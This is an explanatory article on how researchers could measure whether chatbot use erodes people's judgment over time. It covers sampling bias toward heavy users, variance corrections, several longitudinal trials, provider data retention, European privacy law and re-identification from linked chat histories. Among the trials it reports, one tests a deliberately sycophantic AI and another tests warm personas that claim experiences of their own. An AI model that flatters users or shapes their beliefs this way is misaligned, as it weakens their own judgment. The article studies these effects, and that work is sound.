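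The groups differed on every dimension the researchers measured. People active on 26 days or more had more conversations per day, wrote longer sentences, and used the chatbot for more complex and professional tasks. They already did this near the start, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. A sample of conversations would heavily overrepresent these people.

The problem also affects public data. WildChat is a large collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and it is widely used to study how people use chatbots. It doesn't record accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson treated each scrambled internet address as a user. They first removed 3,099 addresses that were probably shared networks, because their conversations were too numerous or spanned too many countries, states or languages. These were under 0.2% of the addresses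 but had about 21% of the conversations. Even without them, the pattern of tasks in WildChat resembled that of the most active Bing Copilot users, so a disempowerment rate from WildChat would probably describe an unusual group of people.

A provider could correct for heavy users without anyone reading a longer history, by weighting each sampled conversation in inverse proportion to the number of conversations its account had in the same period. This gives the average of users' own rates, but not the share of users affected, which still depends on how the flagged conversations are distributed among users.

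### Why repeated users widen the margin of error

Conversations from the same person resemble each other. Someone who asked Claude on Monday whether their partner is a narcissist is more likely than another user to ask something similar on Thursday. A second conversation from the same person therefore adds less information than one from someone new, and a margin of error calculated as if all conversations were unrelated will be too narrow.

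Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. Each conversation scores 1 if the model flags it and 0 if not, and σ² is the variance of one score. The total score of m unrelated conversations has variance mσ². If the conversations come from the same user, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two of that user's scores. The variance of the total is then mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], and the bracketed factor is the design effect.

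With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The confidence interval should be about 1.7 times (the square root of 2.8) as wide as for independent conversations. In that case, 1.5 million conversations would carry as much information as about 536,000 from separate people.

The correlation ρ depends closely on how flags are spread over users. If a few users have a fraction q of their conversations flagged and everyone else has none, ρ is almost exactly q when flags are rare. It is about 0.5 if half of each affected user's conversations are flagged, and zero if all users have the same risk. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 1 affected user in 260. Anyone who estimated the correlation to correct the intervals would therefore also have much of what they need to convert the conversation rate into a user rate.

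Sharma and colleagues calculate their intervals with the Wilson method, which treats each conversation as independent. In their description of the sample, they don't mention the number of users, a cap on conversations per user, or an adjustment for people who appear more than once. For actualized reality distortion, they report a rate of 0.048%, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. If repeat users inflated the variance by a factor of 2.8 (the design effect), the interval would widen to roughly 0.042% to 0.054%.

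Whether they need this correction depends on how much of the week's traffic they sampled, because m is the number of conversations per user in the sample. When users differ in activity, m is an average weighted towards heavy users, such as the 47 in the invented service above. If the sample included every conversation on that service, the design effect at a correlation of 0.2 would be about 10, and the intervals would need to be 3.2 times wider. If it included 1 conversation in 100, the design effect would be about 1.09, and the correction would widen the intervals by less than 5%. The 1.5 million conversations are a random selection from a popular service, so the true correction may be small.

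Misratings are probably a bigger source of error for the headline rates, but repeated users could matter more in the feedback data. Sharma and colleagues had about 42,900 feedback conversations per month and calculated intervals from 500 random resamples of each month's conversations. If a few enthusiastic people rated many long conversations with the same companion persona, this method would count them as many people, and a jump from one month to the next would look more certain than it is. The usual remedy is to resample users, keeping each person's conversations together. That requires knowing which conversations came from the same user, but according to Anthropic, users who rate a conversation share its text anonymously.

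### When the rate rises, who has changed?

The rate per conversation can rise without any user changing. Suppose 0.5% of practical users' conversations with an assistant have disempowerment potential, compared with 8% of advice seekers' conversations. If advice seekers' share of all conversations grows from 10% in January to 20% in December, the overall rate rises from 1.25% to 2%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

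The advice seekers' share could have doubled because new ones joined, because practical users left, or because the same advice seekers now open more chats. In the last case, people's behavior has changed, but no single conversation has become worse. Every user might also be growing more dependent while the overall rate stays flat, because new practical users offset the increase.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that changes in Bing Copilot's user population were about three times larger than changes within individual users, mainly because those who joined later differed from those who joined earlier. Over six months, the chatbot's traffic as a whole shifted towards harder tasks. Information gathering, meaning research that takes more than a quick answer, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of conversations, and simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude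 that people were learning to do more with the chatbot, but individual users changed much less. Their messages grew 6 to 10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 2% at most.

The study shows that a trend in traffic can badly mislead us about individuals, even over half a year. It doesn't show that judgment drift is rare, because it measured broad features such as task type and sentence length, and a person could keep asking the same kinds of questions while thinking less about the answers.

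The mix of users can also distort comparisons between assistants. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found that users' hostility towards the assistant varied 13-fold across models, mainly because the models attracted different people. Part of the evidence is that hostility differed across models far more in opening messages, which users write before the model has replied, than in messages after a reply. The data came from sites where people test models against each other, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, but the method may be useful elsewhere. A disempowerment researcher could rate opening messages separately to see what users bring with them. For returning users, though, earlier chats with the assistant may have helped to shape the opening message, and only linking each user's conversations could separate that influence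 from the user's own habits.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a shift in topics explained the increase in disempowerment potential in the Claude feedback data. The riskiest topics did become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within those topics, so the shift can't account for the whole increase. A change in which users leave ratings still could. Anthropic also raises the possibility that users report fewer basic mistakes as models improve, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the feedback even if their number stayed the same.

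A simple model makes the difference between these explanations precise. Let y be some measure of a person's behavior, such as the share of their chats in a given week in which they ask the assistant to decide for them. For person i in week t,

y = a_i + b_i·t + error.

Here a_i is the person's starting level, b_i is their change per week, and the error covers everything else, including misratings and unusual weeks. Judgment drift would appear in b_i, while a difference between people who have always asked for decisions and people who never do would appear in a_i.

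To estimate b_i, researchers need measurements of the same person at different times. Subtracting an early measurement from a later one cancels a_i and leaves b_i times the number of weeks between them, plus the difference between the two errors. If each measurement comes from different people, a_i does not cancel. The average in any week is then the average a_i of the people present plus t times their average b_i, so when it rises, researchers can't tell whether people are changing or a new group with higher starting levels has arrived.

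Researchers could still estimate the average b_i without linking each user's conversations if the user base stayed the same and they sampled users from it at random each time, because the average a_i would stay roughly constant. But they wouldn't know how individuals differ. If half the users became more dependent and the other half became less dependent by the same amount, the average change would be zero. Consumer chatbots also gain and lose users all the time, as the Bing Copilot data show.

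Detecting change in one person takes at least two measurements, and two are rarely enough. Suppose researchers score a person once a week on the four-level severity scale, counting none as 0 and severe as 3, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5. After ten weeks, the standard error of the estimated weekly change is about 0.055. A person who drifts upward by half a level over those ten weeks changes by 0.05 a week, which is smaller than the error. After a full year of weekly scores, the error falls to about 0.005, and drift at that pace would be easy to detect. Researchers can also average over many people, though rare outcomes require a large number of them.

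The straight line is also an assumption. In the invented case of Nora, the chats about her boyfriend would score none for two weeks and mild for the next eight. A line through her weekly scores rises by about 0.1 of a level per week, but the whole increase happened in week three. Some real habits may also form early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users and found that ways of addressing the chatbot formed quickly and then settled. A study that began two months after people signed up would find almost no change in such habits and might conclude that the chatbot had no influence on them.

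b_i also doesn't show why a person changed. Researchers can try to separate the effects of experience and product updates by comparing people who started at different dates. If newcomers and long-time users both shift in the week of a model update, the update is the likelier cause. If people shift after about the same number of weeks of use, whenever they started, experience is likelier. The comparison works best when later starters resemble earlier ones, which was not true of Bing Copilot's users in 2024.

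## What have studies that follow the same people found?

Researchers who measure the same people more than once have mostly recruited volunteers. Some teams asked people to chat with an AI for several weeks, one paid ChatGPT users to go without it, and another surveyed the same users of a companion chatbot a year apart. Most of these studies measured loneliness, attachment or well-being, all of which can change while a person's judgment stays the same. A few also measured a belief or an action, which are closer to disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it.

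### Several weeks of daily chats

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, was part of a project that also analyzed OpenAI's logs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Surveys covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. These outcomes are related to disempowerment but don't measure it directly, although emotional dependence overlaps with the attachment and reliance that Sharma and colleagues count as amplifying factors.

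By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less (a coefficient of −0.02 for both). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot or the time of year caused these changes. People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than their starting scores predicted. The largest coefficient was 0.10, for emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone who was becoming lonelier may have chatted more as a result. Most people stayed near the five-minute minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

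Fang and colleagues found that, among people who chatted for longer, those with non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, became more emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. The difference was small (a coefficient of 0.05) and came from one of many comparisons. The finding runs against what ratings of single transcripts would suggest, since practical conversations had the lowest rates of disempowerment potential in the Claude study. Fang and colleagues suggest that some heavy users may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving and lose confidence in their own decisions, but they did not test this.

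Participants first rated their emotional dependence after a week of use, when the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Any dependence that formed that week therefore counted as part of the starting level. This could hide a real effect, since Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that people settle early into a way of addressing a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an AI behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. This gave them five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them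 to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional subjects and others discussed UK policy. Of these participants, 89% finished the study. In a separate trial, the researchers asked 1,506 people to have one conversation and come back a month later, and 87% finished.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Participants also grew more attached. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. A rater with one transcript could not see either trend, or tell that someone wanted the conversations more while enjoying them less. However, much of the rise in sadness came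 in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may be a response to the end of the trial.

The researchers scored each person repeatedly, so they could group people by how their own scores changed. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%, while 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence is forming. That figure alone is weak evidence, since random changes in two unrelated scores would put about a quarter of people in each group. The difference between versions is more informative, because chance would affect all of them alike. Wanting rose while liking fell for about 4 more people in every 100 with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and the increase was about 9 in every 100 for people who had a warm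 version and also discussed emotional subjects.

Kirk and colleagues also found that after four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions were 11 points more inclined than the others to say that AI seems conscious, and 5 points more inclined to believe that it is. Most participants still thought it isn't conscious. After a single conversation, the difference in belief was under 1 point and could have been chance. The change after four weeks is the kind of change in beliefs about reality that concerns Sharma and colleagues, and it took repeated use to produce. Kirk and colleagues couldn't score it as an error because people still disagree about whether an AI could be conscious.

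Using the warm versions for four weeks made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the AI more, scoring 7 points higher in the first week and 10 in the last. The reliance score combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information, so it partly measures action but doesn't separate people who acted on advice from people who only wanted to talk. Giving the AI access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, which is some evidence that memory doesn't greatly change the relationship, at least within a month.

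*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found even less overall change after three weeks with a commercial companion chatbot. The study randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 (85%) finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their ratings of how the activity affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support in the first two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

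With about 78 people in each group, however, a trial like this would usually detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss effects of the size that larger studies find. The trial also gives a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how a chatbot affected them. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but a separate 18-item scale of social health showed no such link. All of these outcomes are related to disempowerment, but none concerns how people make up their minds.

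### What people did after the chat ended

Chat logs rarely record whether someone acted on advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned, and the researchers asked them whether they had followed any advice.

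Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the AI, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The rate stayed above 60% even for advice that an AI rater judged hard to reverse, time-consuming or highly consequential. It rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the AI had background information on the person. Most of these actions presumably happened where no transcript would record them.

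Following advice does not by itself show disempowerment, however, since a person can act on good advice for their own reasons. The advice in this study was mostly sound. A safety filter checked every message before it reached a participant, and when the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of all the AI's messages. Luettgau and colleagues did not ask whether the actions fitted people's values, or whether people would have done the same without the AI. The high rate in the hobby group suggests that some people readily say they followed advice.

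The advice had no lasting effect on well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but two to three weeks later the difference was close to zero. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may simply be more willing to make changes.

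By the follow-up, about 6 to 8% of participants in each group had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or become clearly worse, whether they had talked about their problems or their hobbies. Without the control group, even researchers who could link advice seekers' conversations to their later symptoms might have blamed the advice.

AI advice may influence people's decisions less than they say when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ across the three groups. The experiment measured action directly, but only in a single session, so it can't show whether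 people would give more weight to the AI's view after months of use.

People can also resist advice on moral questions. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of personalized models over time, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was poor. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing value judgment. If researchers repeated it with the same people over several months and found that they became less able to reject poor reasons, that would be evidence of judgment drift.

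*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people over three weeks. They were assigned to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group with no AI. People usually prefer to take such questions to close friends and family. This preference was slightly weaker with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (a standardized effect of 0.19).

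The change appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. It was associated with feeling understood by the AI and did not seem to come from greater certainty. In the invented case of Nora, who stops mentioning her friend Ana to the assistant, a researcher could have used this measure to ask whether she now prefers the assistant to Ana. But the measure records an inclination, and someone who says they would ask an AI may still call a friend.

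### Two weeks without an assistant

Chat logs can't show the effects of stopping AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone.

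About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A rater who scored those chats one at a time would probably have found little of concern.

The two-week group nevertheless became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt more supported by others (0.10), while their working time did not change significantly. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

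Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice, and competence, although neither had differed significantly at the end of the 14 days. Autonomy and competence are closer to empowerment than loneliness is, but the study measured them as feelings. Someone may feel entirely free after their judgment has drifted, or feel proud of giving up AI for two weeks without making better decisions.

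The effect on loneliness was larger for people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, but the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. Milton and colleagues likewise found that self-rated dependence was associated with frequency and growth in use, but not with session length. A transcript doesn't show how long someone has had an account or how their use has grown.

The trial's final survey reached 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because full compliance paid $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. By the later follow-up, about a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group were missing. The difference in loneliness would disappear only if the missing people in the one-day group were about half a standard deviation less lonely than those who answered, assuming that the missing people in the two-week group resembled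 the rest of their group. So drop-out alone is unlikely to explain the result, though it could have changed its size. The original effect was also close to the threshold for statistical significance.

Another weakness is that the researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This would exclude anyone who felt unable to do without it, and those people are the most relevant to a study of dependence. Of those who completed the two weeks, 81% complied fully.

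Participants also knew that they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI for much less time than the one-day group, but ChatGPT usage did not differ significantly between the groups among the 326 people who shared their usage data. Either the participants' reports were inaccurate, or the usage data were too few and too variable to show a real difference.

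People can also stop using a chatbot involuntarily. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes analyses of Reddit posts that found more sadness and worse mental health after two updates to AI companions, mainly among users who felt they had lost an attachment figure. The ChatGPT users who agreed to stop showed no such distress on average. The difference may arise because the chatbots were of different kinds, because the Reddit users had no choice, or because upset people are more likely to post.

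### A year with a companion, and those who stopped

Experiments of a few weeks can't show how reliance develops over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Both surveys measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for company, how much they confided in them, and their well-being. The second also measured time spent with others in person. The study did not measure beliefs, values or actions in the sense used by Sharma and colleagues, and it did not assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot.

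People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (standardized coefficient 0.43), and also used them more for company and confided in them more. Those with high engagement in the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being in the first. They also spent less time with other people (coefficient −0.17 for intensity of use), which explained much of the link between engagement and lower well-being. Engagement in the first survey predicted later well-being only through continued engagement, and these indirect associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03).

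Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only once, at the same point as later chatbot use, so the order of events is unclear. A person might see friends less because of the chatbot, or use the chatbot more after losing touch with friends. The deactivation experiment makes the first explanation more plausible, because contact with other people rose when researchers took the chatbot away. But several people worked on both studies, and both rely on participants' own reports of their social lives.

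Of the 439 people who came back, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the analysis and scored their later intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure as zero. Leaving them out would have limited the study to people who liked chatbots enough to keep using them for a year. The findings were consistent when the analysis was repeated with only the 331 who were still using chatbots.

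A score of zero describes how much people used the chatbot, but it is the same for someone who grew bored, someone who quit after a bad experience and someone whose partner objected. The paper also describes these people in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If they had only stopped using Character.AI, some may have moved to a different assistant, and a zero would be wrong for them. For research on disempowerment, why people stopped may matter more than the fact that they did, because someone who left after noticing that they couldn't decide alone has shown some judgment.

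A bigger problem is that the study lost 63% of its participants, largely because most of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Participants who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, and those with lower well-being were more likely to.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which estimates from the first survey how likely each person was to return and adjusts the later results for it. The model relies on first-survey answers, so it can't account for people who left because they lost control of their chatbot use six months later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that two surveys a year apart can't show fluctuations in between.

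### Attachment, addiction or habit

Researchers disagree about what to call the pattern in which people keep returning to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* applies attachment theory, the psychology of bonds such as those between children and parents. The strongest evidence for this view is grief. Users mourn a companion after an update, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. This is better evidence than a survey answer because researchers observed participants choosing to give up some time. But people also say goodbye out of courtesy, and many said it to the coldest version of the AI.

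The case for addiction is weaker. Addictive use continues despite harm, but Kirk and colleagues found no general harm to health over four weeks, only no benefit. In addiction, a larger dose usually strengthens dependence, but the warmest version of their AI was less appealing than a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement, in which time with the AI crowds out healthier activities, describes their findings better. The deactivation experiment fits this account, since people who stopped saw more of others and showed no general decline in mood. However, a trial of the general population over a few weeks would include few severe cases.

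This matters for disempowerment because someone who has handed over their decisions could still test negative for addiction. Many of the young adults Milton and colleagues surveyed called themselves dependent but rejected the usual statements about distress. Nora could also go two weeks without an assistant, feel fine, and then go back to asking it what to text.

### How close the measures come to judgment

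The table shows, for each study that followed people over time, which measure came closest to beliefs, values or actions.

| Study | Time followed | Closest measure | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Emotional dependence (neighboring) | Survey |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Belief that AI is conscious | Survey |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, with a survey 4 weeks later | Perceived effect on relationships (neighboring) | Survey |
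| Luettgau and colleagues | 2 to 3 weeks | Following advice (action) | Survey |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Inclination to ask AI or close others for advice (neighboring) | Survey |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 5 weeks | Feeling of autonomy and competence (neighboring) | Survey |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Time with others in person (neighboring) | Survey |

None of these measures would show whether a person's value judgments are still their own or whether they see their own situation accurately. A more direct test would be to give participants a problem to settle without AI at the start and a similar one at the end. Researchers could give Nora a short account of a quarrel between two strangers, ask her who was in the wrong and why, and repeat this with a new quarrel ten weeks later. If her reasons became less thorough, or she wanted to consult the assistant before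 answering, that would be evidence of drift. The study would also need a group without an assistant, since people may put less effort into the same kind of task when they see it again.

Self-report suits some of these outcomes better than others. Loneliness is a feeling, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. People can misremember whether they followed advice, and Zhao and colleagues found that reported and logged use of ChatGPT could give different results. Drift in judgment is the hardest to measure this way, because the person may not have noticed it. If participants both answer surveys and donate their chat logs, researchers can compare what people say about their decisions with what they asked the assistant.

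Most of the studies were also short compared with the years of drift that worry Sharma and colleagues. Large trials can detect a small average change within a month, but they reveal little about any one person. In the earlier example of someone who drifts upward by 0.05 of a severity level each week, an estimate of the drift from four weekly scores has a standard error of about 0.22 a week, more than four times the drift itself. Across 2,000 people who all drift at the same pace, the standard error of the average falls to 0.005, and the drift is easy to detect. If only a few of them drifted, the average would hardly move and the individual scores would be too noisy to identify them. Finding those people would take a much longer study or many more measurements of each person.

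## Why are conversations not linked, and what would a linked history reveal?

A provider can already link one person's conversations, as Clio's counts of accounts show. Users sign in to an account, and the list of past chats they can scroll through is a linked history. Researchers can't follow users through these records because company policy forbids it, old chats disappear, and data protection law sets conditions. Caution is also reasonable, since months of one person's chats reveal far more about them than the same chats mixed in with a million others.

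### What Anthropic's staff may do

In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, an article for users, Anthropic commits to studying only broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior".

Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic enforces this. Clio reads the raw conversations inside a restricted computing environment, and only clusters leave it. A few authorized employees can enter that environment and open individual records. Some staff can also read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's usage policy.

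Anthropic links conversations by account when it looks for abuse, but not when it studies people whom Claude may be harming. In its safety runs, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check so that staff can find the people responsible. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that had all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Sharma and colleagues argue that disempowerment may also be invisible in any single conversation.

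There is a case for treating abuse investigations and studies of judgment drift differently. An abuse investigation ends with a decision about a few accounts, so investigators have to know which ones. A study of judgment drift would need the histories of a great many people who have done nothing wrong, but wouldn't need to identify them.

The scope of the research rule is less clear. A count of users with three or more flagged conversations would not describe any individual, but a computer would have to go through each user's history to produce it. Anthropic's wording could rule out that step, or it could rule out only a person looking at the result for one user.

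Anthropic already allows some linking for people who take part in its research interviews. It tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. If someone takes part in several interviews, it may analyze the answers together to see how their views change.

### Old chats disappear or lose their owner

The table shows how long Anthropic and OpenAI keep consumer data as of mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary Chat FAQ*. Both companies make exceptions for legal obligations.

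| Data | Provider | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats the user keeps | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them |
| Chats the user deletes | Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Chats that users allow for model training | Anthropic | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Chats that users rate | Anthropic | 5 years |
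| Chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Anthropic | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 years |

Sharma and colleagues relied on rated chats for their year-long trend because Anthropic keeps standard chats only for these limited periods. But Anthropic separates this feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it. The conversations kept long enough to show a year of change were therefore no longer linked to the people who wrote them.

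A company could link a person's rated chats without keeping their email address by replacing it with a random code that stays the same each time that person leaves a rating. The resulting histories would be very incomplete, though. Someone who rates one chat in fifty would leave two data points from a hundred conversations, and those two would probably be unusually good or bad.

Users create a different kind of gap when they delete conversations. Someone who regrets asking an assistant whether to leave her husband may delete the thread, and the provider then has to delete its copy. In a study of histories that users had kept, the most embarrassing conversations would be the most likely to be missing, and these may include the best evidence of regret.

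Long studies are possible even when chats are kept only briefly. A provider could score each week's chats before they expire and keep only the scores, so after a year it would have 52 per person. But nobody could later check whether the model had rated the early chats correctly, and the scores would themselves be sensitive personal records.

### What European law restricts and allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also applies to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. It has no rule about linking conversations, so whether a provider may link them depends on several general provisions, most of which have an exception for research.

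Suppose Anthropic replaced Nora's email address with "user 58213" and gathered her forty chats under that number. This is pseudonymization, which under Article 4 of the GDPR means that nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information that the company keeps separately. The chats would still be personal data in Anthropic's hands, because Anthropic would hold the list that connects the number to her. But in a September 2025 case about coded comments that a banking authority had passed to a consultancy, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data may fall outside the law for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Chat histories would rarely meet that condition, since the text itself contains clues to who wrote it.

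The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) assesses the company's published research data against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under these guidelines, data count as anonymous if no combination of attributes is unique to one person, if nobody can match them to information about the same person held elsewhere, and if they support no specific conclusion about an individual. A file of complete histories would fail the first test, because hardly any two people have the same history. Statistics calculated from those histories could still pass all three.

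Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not reuse them in ways that conflict with those purposes. Nora typed her questions to get advice about her boyfriend, and assessing her judgment over ten weeks is a different purpose. But the same article treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89. The provider would still have to tell users about the new use, and users could generally object to it.

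Article 5 also limits how long a company may keep data that identify people, and again allows longer storage if the data are used only for research. Privately funded research can qualify, but a provider that measured users' dependence in order to increase it could hardly claim this exception.

Health data have stronger protection than most personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using information about a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research that EU or national law permits with suitable safeguards. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for vulnerability, which includes mental health crises, so their ratings would almost certainly be health data if they were linked to identifiable people. A provider without explicit consent would have to rely on research laws that differ from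 country to country.

Article 89 also requires researchers to use data that don't identify anyone whenever such data would answer their question. Linking each user's conversations to measure how often Claude confirms conspiracy theories would be hard to justify if a random sample of conversations is enough. Researchers have a much better argument for linking if they want to know whether the same people argue with Claude less in month six than in month one, because they can't learn that from separate conversations.

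Raw chats are often personal data, so most of these provisions also apply when a model rates one conversation at a time. Linking conversations increases the risk to users, so a provider would have to offer more protection and would normally have to formally assess the risks before starting. None of the provisions rules out a well-protected study of linked histories, so Anthropic's own research rule is probably stricter than European law.

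### Why a history exposes more than its parts

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users for researchers, with each username replaced by a number. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold and homes sold in a local subdivision. She had also searched for information about numb fingers, single men in their sixties and a dog that urinated on everything.

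AOL withdrew the data and apologized, but other people had already copied them. The user number meant to protect Arnold also linked her searches to each other. If AOL had published the same 20 million searches without user numbers, nothing would have connected "landscapers in Lilburn" to the search about numb fingers.

The effect follows from simple multiplication. If a population has N people and a share p₁ of them fit the first detail, p₂ the second and so on, then the number of people who fit all the details is about

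N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

provided the details are unrelated. Suppose Nora lives in a country with 60 million adults and mentions four facts about herself in four different chats. The shares below are invented.

| Detail | Share of adults | People who fit every detail so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular mid-sized town | 1 in 500 | 120,000 |
| Works as a midwife | 1 in 1,000 | 120 |
| Grew up abroad | 1 in 10 | 12 |
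| Has a twin | 1 in 50 | 0.24 |

The last figure means that, by chance, a country of this size would contain an average of 0.25 people with all four characteristics. Anyone who finds a midwife in that town who grew up abroad and has a twin has almost certainly found Nora. A detail narrows the group less if it is related to one she already gave, so it would have added little if she had also said that her boyfriend lived in the same town.

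Clio's auditor would miss the privacy risk of linking chats because it rates each text separately. Its scale runs from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues accept a 3, which means that the details might narrow the author down to a few thousand people. That is a reasonable standard for separate texts. But if two chats from the same account each narrow the author down to 3,000 people out of 60 million, and the details are unrelated, the expected number of other people who fit both is about 0.15, so two acceptable chats can together identify one person.

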